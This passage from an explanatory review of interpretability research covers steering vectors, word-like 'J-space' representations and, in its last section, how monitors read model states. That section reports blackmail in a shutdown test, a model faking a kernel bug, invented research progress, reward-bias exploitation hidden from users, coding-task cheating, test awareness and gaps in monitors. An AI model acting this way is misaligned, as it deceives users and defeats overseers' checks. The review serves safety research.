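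Nadaf cites a more extreme example from 2024, in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. In Nadaf's own tests of function vectors, whether a vector built with one prompt template worked on another depended largely on the task. The similarity in direction between the two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation.

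Orthogonal vectors can still work through the same mechanism. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the state's component along (1, 1)/√2. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but adding either one changes that component by 0.71. The same is possible with more vectors in more dimensions, but each vector has a smaller effect. If 800 exactly orthogonal vectors of length 1 had equal effects along a single direction, each could have at most 1/√800, or about 3.5%, of the effect of a vector of length 1 in that direction. Each would have to be at least 28 times as long to have the same effect, unless later layers respond nonlinearly.

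A similar calculation limits how much of such vectors' squared length can lie in the dark subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B this subspace has 205 dimensions, so 800 exactly orthogonal vectors can have at most 26% of their squared length there on average. A set of orthogonal steering vectors this large therefore can't consist mainly of directions that W_U maps close to zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the model's behaviour can never single out one steering vector. A small vector v added at a middle layer changes the logits by approximately W_U J v. If some other vector v_0 satisfies W_U J v_0 = 0, then

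W_U J (v + v_0) = W_U J v

so v and v + v_0 have the same effect to first order. This is correct, but such a v_0 may not exist, because the logits have far more dimensions than the state. And since J depends on the prompt, a v_0 that is invisible on one prompt may be visible on the next. For the two vectors to be equivalent in general, the equation has to hold on every prompt at once.

To support the claim that invisible directions are common, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the state's dimensions have no measurable effect on the logits. They based this estimate on how much the states varied, not on the logits. Using states collected on 200 prompts, they counted the directions along which the variation exceeded a small threshold, and found 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

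But a direction with low variance can still have a large effect. The sample also limits the count, since 200 states can differ along at most 199 directions, however many affect the model's behaviour. The percentages are also wrong. If 57 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions count, the remaining dimensions make up 98.6% of the total, but the paper gives 94.3%. All six published percentages are consistent with dividing the counts by 1,000 instead of by the width of the state.

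Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the logits in a separate experiment, and the results contradict the estimate. They steered each model with a vector for a trait such as formality, then added a random orthogonal vector of the same length. The random vector moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as the steering vector. If around 90% of the dimensions had no effect, a random vector should have moved the logits much less.

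They draw the opposite conclusion from a comparison with another control, in which a random vector replaces the steering vector. Adding the orthogonal vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as this replacement did. But replacing a vector with a roughly perpendicular one of equal length moves the state √2 times as far as adding a vector of that length. The greater distance alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, and four of Qwen's five ratios are within 0.02 of that. Llama's ratios are lower, so something else must also be reducing them.

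The evidence from the models' text is better, though it supports a weaker claim. Classifiers scored the outputs for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random orthogonal vector typically changed the average score by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. A vector can evidently change many logits without changing a particular trait much. Someone who observes only the trait can't tell which of these vectors was added, so they can't infer how the vector aligns with the vocabulary.

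In one test, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave almost the same scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as strong evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But the test compares the vectors only with each other, so the similar scores might also mean that neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Researchers often label a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature by the texts on which it is active, but steering with its direction doesn't always produce more text on the same subject. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished input features, which capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. Nadaf reports that they rarely found both properties in one feature.

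An SAE uses one vector to measure a feature's activation and another to write the feature back into the state. The first vector may identify French text accurately, for example, even if adding the second to the state does little to make the model write French. Park and colleagues' theorem linking measurement to steering doesn't rule this out at earlier layers.

Billa found a similar difference without using an SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, probes distinguished prompts with the target answer from other prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. But steering towards "November" at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised that word's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the best layer for steering.

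## What runs through word-like representations and what runs outside them

A probe can read information from a state even where steering with that information fails. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports a similar division inside the vector for a single concept. The researchers split such vectors into a sum of a few J-lens vectors, which is the part that lies in the J-space, and a remainder. They then changed one part at a time to see which behaviours changed with it.

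The J-lens vectors, not the singular values of W_U, determine the remainder, so it differs from the dark subspace. It contains directions that strongly affect the logits through W_U as well as directions that have almost no effect through it. The experiments test whether a direction has to resemble a few particular words to affect behaviour.

### Splitting a concept in two

Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for a concept by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "Tell me about" and the concept's name, recording the model's state just before its answer, and subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the vector, here a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance.

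In one test, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They replaced the model's choice ("soccer") with an item outside its ten most likely answers ("rugby") and counted how often the new item entered the top five.

| What they swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The J-space parts of the concept vectors | 59% |
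| The remainders | 5% |

Every change to the state had the same length, which makes the comparison fair per unit of length but alters the proportions in which the parts normally occur. The J-space part has 6.5% of the squared length, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is about 97% as long. Making their lengths equal therefore makes the J-space part nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it usually is.

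A second test makes this explanation unlikely. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its internal states, added a concept's vector while it read the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The J-space part of the vector produced correct reports nearly as often as the J-lens vector itself, while the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

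The same split is more informative for reasoning, where the model uses a concept it doesn't have to say. In the earlier prompt about the animal that spins webs, the model must get from "spider" to "8". On 50 two-step prompts like this, swapping the J-lens vector for the unspoken concept with another concept's vector changed the answer to the one that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

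To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unspoken step without using the lens. They averaged the model's states over prompts that hint at the same thing (China, for example) through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the unspoken steps. The J-space part of this vector, now a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, typically explained 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, about the same as swapping the raw J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%.

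That 28% is too large to ignore. The remainder might affect the answer directly, or later layers might use it to rebuild the concept in the J-space, and the rebuilt concept would then determine the answer.

### Holding the J-space coordinates fixed

The researchers used a control called clamping to tell these apart. They first ran the model on the unchanged prompt and recorded, at every position and layer, the state's coordinates along the J-lens vectors that made up the J-space part, plus the J-lens vector for the word naming the concept. Then they ran the prompt again with the remainder swapped. They kept resetting those coordinates to the recorded values and left everything else in the state alone.

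If the columns of V are the relevant J-lens vectors, c holds the recorded coordinates, and V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse that measures the current ones, the reset is

h ← h + V(c − V⁺h)

A toy model shows what this achieves. Its state has two coordinates, a word-like one, w, and a remainder, r. A later block adds r to w, and the model outputs "8" if the new w is positive and "6" if it is negative.

| | Before the block | After the block | Answer |
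|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 8 |
| Remainder swapped | (1, −3) | (−2, −3) | 6 |
| Remainder swapped, w clamped | (1, −3) | (2, −3) | 8 |

The swap changes the answer even though the final step reads only w. Clamping removes the effect because the block can no longer pass it on through w. If the final step read w + r, the clamped state would give −1 and the answer would still change to "6". An effect that remains after clamping must therefore reach the answer without passing through the clamped coordinates.

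In Sonnet 4.5, clamping reduced the remainder's success on two-step questions from 28% to 6%. Success fell from 5% to zero in the naming task and nearly to zero with implanted thoughts. Most of the remainder's influence on these answers therefore depended on a small set of word-like coordinates.

The 6% is hard to interpret because clamping not only prevents the new concept from entering the J-space but also keeps the old one there. In the toy model that reads w + r, a swap to r = −1 would leave a total of 1 under clamping, so the answer would stay "8" even though the remainder had pushed towards "6". The 6% therefore measures how often the remainder overrides the original concept when that concept is left intact. Clamping the coordinates to their average over many prompts would better show what the remainder can do alone.

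### The same fact in different tasks

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing a fact in the J-space changes everything the model does with that fact, as it would if the J-space were the only part of the state that mattered. They used short passages whose language is obvious but never named, and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question or instruction.

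| Task on a Spanish passage | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

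Across eight passages, the model's answers to the questions in the first four rows followed the swap on essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of the odd sentence hardly changed. The J-lens found the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so the concept was present when the model continued the passage, but the continuation didn't depend on it. *J-Space* interprets this as two routes for the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

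The swap did not change the states at the passage's own tokens, so attention could still read from them. The same was true when the model answered direct questions, yet those answers followed the swap, so the tasks do differ in what they depend on. But continuation may still depend on the unaltered word-like directions at the passage's positions.

A test with line lengths closes that gap, because its swap covered every position. The model read text broken into lines of roughly equal width and continued it, starting new lines in about the right places. No number words appeared in the J-lens during this task, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for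 the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Results were similar across eleven passages.

For line wrapping, though, the state probably contained so little of the J-lens vectors for the numbers that swapping their coordinates hardly changed it. The model wrapped its lines correctly while the lens found no count at all, which is better evidence that it used the line length without representing it in the J-space. The language, by contrast, was in the J-space, but the model did not need it there to continue the text.

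An experiment on imagination suggests that word-like representations can disagree with the rest of the model's internal state. Researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. Across this and three similar categories, such as imagining that a present-tense sentence was in the past, the instruction raised the imagined property's name in the J-lens, typically by several standard deviations. A probe for whether the text actually had that property, with 25 J-lens directions removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas text that did have the property moved it by three to six. Conversely, a real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe strongly while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects, but the remainder evidently still represents properties of the actual text despite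 the instruction.

Even a J-lens vector can matter for one instruction and not for another. Given a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, Sonnet 4.5 can name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the first third of the middle layers left its ability to name the described country almost intact, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Testing only the first instruction, and only at the earlier depth, would therefore have missed the vector's effect.

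### Ablation over fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing whatever concepts were in the J-space. At each position, over a range of middle layers, they set the state's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero. They excluded the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking the model's next word. They used three strengths of ablation, which covered different ranges of layers.

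The heaviest ablation cut Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It changed next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had inferred about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The text stayed fluent but became more generic.

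The results on twelve of the fourteen tasks fall into two groups:

| Almost unaffected by the heaviest ablation | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Two-step questions |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Completing analogies |
| Classifying sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

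The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The model did much better under ablation when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

They describe the left-hand tasks as shallow classification, comparison or recall, and the right-hand ones as depending on inferred content. The table also fits a simpler description. In every task on the left, the model chooses among options or copies from the text, while in every task on the right it must produce words that the prompt doesn't supply. Performance on knowledge questions holds up when the answers are listed but drops when they aren't. Exempting the most likely next tokens protects the next word but not a word the model will need several tokens later, so part of the damage could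 be to finding words rather than to reasoning. Multiple-choice questions that need two steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

The control for this experiment was also rather weak because it removed random directions, which contain less of the state than the ten most active J-lens vectors do. A related experiment used a better control, which disturbed the state by the same amount as the ablation. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness, ablating the J-space made the narration detached and mechanical, while the control left it close to normal. Ablation had the same effect when the model described another person's feelings, so the change was not specific to how the model describes itself.

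### What the weights amplify

The J-space has more influence than its small share of the variance would suggest, perhaps partly because later layers respond to it unusually strongly. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of length 1 into the next layer's MLP and measured the gain, which is the length of the output relative to the typical length for a random direction. The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle ones, and fell again near the end. The gain for the directions that individual MLP neurons write stayed near 1 in all layers.

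The remainder still matters. In the concept vectors described above, the J-space part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. If the J-space part has a gain of 10 and the remainder has a gain of 1, the MLP responds only about 2.6 times as strongly to the J-space part as to the remainder when both are at their natural size. This calculation is rough because an MLP is not linear and its response depends on the rest of the state.

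Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. Disabling the 1% of middle-layer heads that scored highest on transmitting these vectors strongly and keeping them distinct reduced the model's rate of reporting implanted thoughts from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. But in ordinary text, disabling the top-scoring heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

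The matrices that determine what attention heads copy respond far more strongly to J-space directions than to other directions. The matrices that determine where heads attend also respond more strongly to J-space directions, but the difference is smaller. Directions that don't resemble any word, like those in Qwen3-8B's dark subspace, may therefore still help heads attend to the right position.

Strong amplification is partly expected from how the lens works. A J-lens vector comes from the average effect of all later blocks, including the very next MLP, and Ostrow and colleagues proved that the lens favours directions with large and consistent effects. So the tenfold gain is not fully independent evidence that the model treats these directions specially. But this method doesn't guarantee a large gain, since early-layer vectors built the same way had a gain close to 1.

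SAE features provide a partial check, because their directions don't come from the lens. The features most closely aligned with a few J-lens vectors had the highest gain, while the least aligned half had about the same gain as random directions. In some layers the best-aligned features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors themselves, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens captures the relevant directions only approximately. Poorly aligned features mostly tracked things like section headers, loop variables in code and the first digit of a page range, which a model needs to write correct text but seldom has to mention.

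### A lens built from output words

The verbal-report experiments are the most open to the objection that they are circular. A J-lens vector is defined as the direction that best promotes its word, so a part made from such vectors should be better at making the model say the word than a remainder of equal length, whatever role the J-space plays in the model's thinking. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, similarly interpret the lens as an estimate of upcoming words, mostly over a short horizon.

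The results on two-step questions are harder to dismiss, because swapping "spider" for "ant" has to make the model answer "6". In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals started to work earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the vector for "ant" happened to contain some of the vector for "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

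In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude, but the results of the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B were less clear. Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step throughout the two-step test. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy because they used linearly related pairs such as France and Paris. Swaps had only a weak effect on verbal report, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the replication had errors or because Qwen is less capable. Tests with several languages and with misspelt words succeeded. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in some shared space, but is not convinced of all the more detailed claims about its properties.

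Another criticism concerns the word "workspace", which Gurnee and colleagues borrow from global workspace theory. That theory holds that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that a measure of consciousness built on what a model can report is unfalsifiable. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises another of Hoel's objections, that the study keeps little of the theory beyond the parts that accompany reportability anyway.

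The study takes no position on subjective experience and concedes that a transformer has no clear counterpart to the brain's separate modules or recurrent loops. Hoel's objections count more against the name than against the swap results, which would be the same if the J-space were called something else.

### What the split may leave in the remainder

The remainder contains everything that a short sum of J-lens vectors does not fit, including parts of word-like concepts. Nanda expects the lens's vectors to be noisy, so removing one would remove only part of the concept. Some of the remainder's 28% success on two-step questions may therefore come from parts of word-like concepts that the split left in it.

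A direction can fall outside the J-space just because the vocabulary has no single token for it. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" doesn't change the answer, but swapping whole-word vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, from the template lens described earlier, changes it to "German". Over 112 swaps, the J-lens was much less successful for names longer than one token, while the template lens was not.

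Drawing the boundary differently can even reverse the result. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* (2026), Viswanath repeated the implanted-thought test on Llama-3.3-70B but split the concept vectors differently. The "J part" was the component in an ordinary subspace, spanned by the r directions that the average Jacobian weights most heavily.

| r | Model names the concept from the J part | Model names it from the remainder |
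|---|---|---|
| 200 | never | about half the time |
| 2,000 | 80% | never |

Viswanath prefers r = 2,000 because it gave the cleanest separation, so the separation is weak evidence for a natural boundary. At r = 200, the J part held about 6% of the vector's squared length, much like the J-space parts in Claude, but the model reported only the remainder. The methods are too different for this to refute the Claude result, but it shows that a part's small share of the variance isn't enough to identify it as the part a model can report.

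Viswanath also found that injecting the remainder on neutral text raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1, which multiplies its odds against other words by roughly a million to a billion. When asked, the model still denied noticing a thought. The injections were artificial and probably far stronger than anything in normal operation, but they show that the remainder can affect the model's output even when the model doesn't report it.

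Swaps can also fail because they are too weak. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in sixteen kinds of question, such as the capital, language or continent of a country. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, and at double strength 101 did. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases at normal strength, and swaps of small numbers worked in none. Most failures involved concepts whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens misses. The same uncertainty applies to the tasks that a swap did not affect, although in those cases the researchers showed that an identical swap changed the answers to direct questions.

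### Reasoning outside the J-space

In Claude, the remainder has a weak effect when the model has to report a concept or use an unspoken one to reach an answer, but a strong effect on routine processing such as continuing a text in the right language or breaking lines at the right width. Gurnee and colleagues list as a limitation that they can't predict which kind of processing a new task will use.

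A single calculation can also combine routine and deliberate processing. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the researchers traced how J-lens vectors and remainders at each layer of Sonnet 4.5 contributed to the answer. Along with the intermediate results seen in Opus 4.5, the traces contained a J-lens vector for "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70. But swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Across the traces as a whole, most of the influence on the output came through the remainders.

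*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied how other models respond when a tool or user proposes an answer. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 when the correct answer is 127, and the model has to accept the number, reject it or work out its own. On some logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem.

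Kawada and Kellis then split the internal states with the J-lens. In Llama, the J-space held none of the state that determined whether the model adopted the proposal, and they found the same separation in Qwen. The part of the state that the model could use to put a verdict into words was separate from the part that determined its answer. If Claude's pattern were general, the decision should have depended on the J-space, because choosing between a tool's answer and one's own looks like the kind of flexible decision that pattern covers.

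## What monitors can and cannot see

A monitor is any procedure that reads a language model's output or internal state and warns the company running it when the model is about to invent a fact, deceive a user or misuse a tool. Every step from the internal state to the finished text discards some information, so what a monitor can detect depends on which stage it reads.

### From the state to the text

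The three-token model used earlier to explain confidence shows how this happens. It has an RMSNorm, and its unembedding matrix gives zero weight to the third coordinate of the state.

| Final state | Top token | Probability of the top token | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | first | 83% | 0 |
| (3, 0, 4) | first | 68% | 4 |
| (3, 0, −4) | first | 68% | −4 |

If the system always picks the top token, all three states produce the same text. A monitor that reads the probabilities can distinguish the first state from the other two, but only one that reads the state itself can distinguish (3, 0, 4) from (3, 0, −4).

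*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) puts methods for measuring a model's uncertainty in a similar order, from the updates that attention heads and MLPs write, through the hidden state and the token probabilities, to the meanings of the answers. Each stage is derived from the one before, so later stages generally contain less information. But the stage with the most information is not always the best one to measure. In one of the paper's examples, a model's token probabilities were spread over many ways of answering an opinion question, but all the answers took the same side, so comparing meanings gives a better measure. In another, the model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

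The table compares four kinds of monitor by the directions they can register.

| Monitor | What it reads | Directions it can register | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | The tokens the system has picked | Any direction, but only once it has changed a token | Stays silent until the behaviour shows in words |
| Vocabulary lens | The state, through a fixed map and W_U | Directions that resemble single tokens under that map | Misses content that has no single word |
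| Trained probe | The state, through a learned classifier | Any direction that helps to predict one labelled property | Detects information the model doesn't use |
| Natural language autoencoder | The state, through a second model that describes it in prose | Any direction the second model has learned to put into words | Invents details |

A single token from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, while the hidden state that produces it has 4,096 coordinates. But a monitor that reads the text catches harmful words whichever directions in the hidden state produced them. The other monitors are useful mainly for warning earlier and for detecting things the model never writes down.

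### Readable and used

A vocabulary lens can be right or wrong in two ways each, depending on whether the model uses the feature in question.

| | The model uses the feature | The model doesn't use the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **The lens shows it** | Correct detection | False alarm from unused information |
| **The lens doesn't show it** | Missed cause | Correct silence |

"Uses" here means the behaviour the monitor is meant to predict. For example, swapping the J-lens vector corresponding to a passage's language changed which author Claude named but not how it continued the passage.

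A monitor that reads only vocabulary projections would not detect some features that affect a model's behaviour. Examples include the function vector for capital cities in Nadaf's experiments, the dark components that Qwen3-8B needs for copying, and the representations of line length that Claude uses to break lines.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how false alarms can arise. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer themselves, picking the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, as if an objection were coming. The model still went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, and in 11% it stopped.

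In the other experiment, they told the model not to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept still reached the top five words in the J-lens at some point in nearly every trial, just as it did when they told the model to think about it. The model copied the sentence perfectly in both cases. A monitor that searched for the concept would have flagged it under both instructions.

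Neither experiment removed the words from the state, so they may affect something other than the text. Only an intervention could settle that question.

### What the J-lens has caught

Gurnee and colleagues intervened in this way in a well-known safety test of whether a model resorts to blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 plays a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

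The researchers chose 28 tokens that pointed to such recognition and removed their J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers. They ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the test.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Evaluation awareness therefore seems to be a feature that the lens shows and the model uses. Someone who saw only the unaltered model's actions would have recorded no blackmail and might have concluded that the model would never attempt it. One weakness of the comparison is that the baseline was the unaltered model, not one with an equally large set of other directions removed. Directions for words like "fake" and "testing" may also have other functions. The model still didn't attempt blackmail in 167 of the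 180 altered runs, often on the grounds that it is wrong, so awareness of the test was not its only reason to behave well.

The same test shows why a list of words is hard to interpret. "Leverage" and "threatening" appeared in the J-lens just before the model's turn, but the unaltered model did not attempt blackmail in any of its runs. The words could fit either a model that is planning blackmail or one that has noticed the opportunity and is about to decline it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate.

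Researchers also applied the J-lens to transcripts from audits of newer models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and failed, it inserted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic, it ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, which suggests that the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it. These are individual cases chosen by the researchers, so they don't show how often the same words appear in innocent transcripts.

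A fairer test of a monitor uses models deliberately trained to misbehave, along with normal versions for comparison. One such model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this from users. Its J-lens readouts had "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the normal version's readouts, or when the logit lens was applied to the misbehaving model at the same positions.

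Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers made its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests begin with "I", its J-lens readouts contained words such as "fake" and "secretly", while those of a normal version contained almost none. But these words were already common in an earlier version that had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet rewarded for cheating. They may therefore reflect the content of those documents as well as the model's tendency to cheat. The readouts contained no such words on requests unrelated to coding, so the result of such an audit also depends on the choice of prompts.

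Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, because Claude can do automatic tasks without it. A plan whose central concept has no one-token name could also fail to appear clearly. A clean J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and it is weakest for the habits that training has reinforced most.

### Descriptions in prose

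A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of words with a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a state h and writes a description of it, about 500 tokens long. The second copy, which has only the early layers, receives the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original state. Training makes the squared distance

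‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model.

This training target doesn't involve W_U, so how much an NLA's score improves from describing a direction depends on how much the state varies along it, whether W_U suppresses the direction or maps it strongly to the logits. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Omitting a feature with 1% of the variance from every description would lower the score by at most one percentage point, however much the feature affects behaviour.

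Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on ten of the sets. On seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test.

Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it level. These results support the idea that the measure tracks something real, although a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

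The NLA produced both false positives and false negatives. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, its descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's text did, partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even right next to the model's statement that it was in one. A monitor that reads internal states can therefore miss something stated openly in the model's output.

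NLA descriptions also contain false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Further training made the descriptions more informative but didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

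For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

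The researchers tested another description by intervening on the model. When asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one if its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The descriptions mentioned the reward, though the model did not. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into states, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random steering vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce on the public version of the model.

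An NLA takes about 500 tokens to describe each state, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. By contrast, a J-lens readout takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the usual unembedding.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens, which takes less compute than an NLA, gives similar answers. They scored each state by the J-lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation", minus its average for 100 unrelated words. An NLA had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. On these and a sample of 594 others, the J-lens score had an AUROC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position would score higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

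The agreement is good, but flagged positions are rare. At an alarm threshold that 5% of unflagged positions exceed, about 4,700 unflagged positions would raise an alarm, compared with at most 198 flagged ones. The score could help choose transcripts to review, but most of its alarms would probably be false.

An AI agent also used both tools to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The J-lens worked about as well as the NLA on four of them. It did much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against the NLA's 10.0 on the transcript with the rewarded even numbers, and 6.0 against 9.9 on the one with the Russian answer. But the comparison favoured the NLA, because the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study.

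Some information may be inaccessible to both tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes unwanted behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger, even if other methods can detect it in the model's internal states.

### Trained probes

A linear probe doesn't have to translate the hidden state h into words. It computes w · h + b, where the weights w and the offset b are learned in training, and it can put weight on any direction, including those to which W_U is almost insensitive. But someone has to decide in advance what to look for and label examples of it.

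*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a probe to detect answers that a source passage doesn't support. A separate "observer" model processes the finished answer, and the probe reads the observer's states, averaged over the answer's tokens. Once the observer has run, the probe needs only one dot product, which takes less than half a millisecond. Because the observer can process text from any source, this approach also works for models whose internals are secret. But it can't reveal what the original model left out of its answer, because the observer receives only the text.

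A probe on the original model's states can give an earlier warning. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) points out that the state behind each token is available before the model selects that token, so a probe could in principle stop a false statement before it appears. Its probes detected false statements well on 5,000 examples not used in training and added little to the time needed to generate an answer.

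Results like these come from labelled research data. In a live service, false statements may be rarer and topics more varied. Both differences tend to increase the share of alarms that are false.

More powerful probes are not necessarily better monitors. *Grounding Probes* prefers a linear probe because one with several layers can compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the state. Nadaf's test with object colours showed a related problem, in which networks scored well just by learning which colours were common.

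### Detectors built on the suppressed directions

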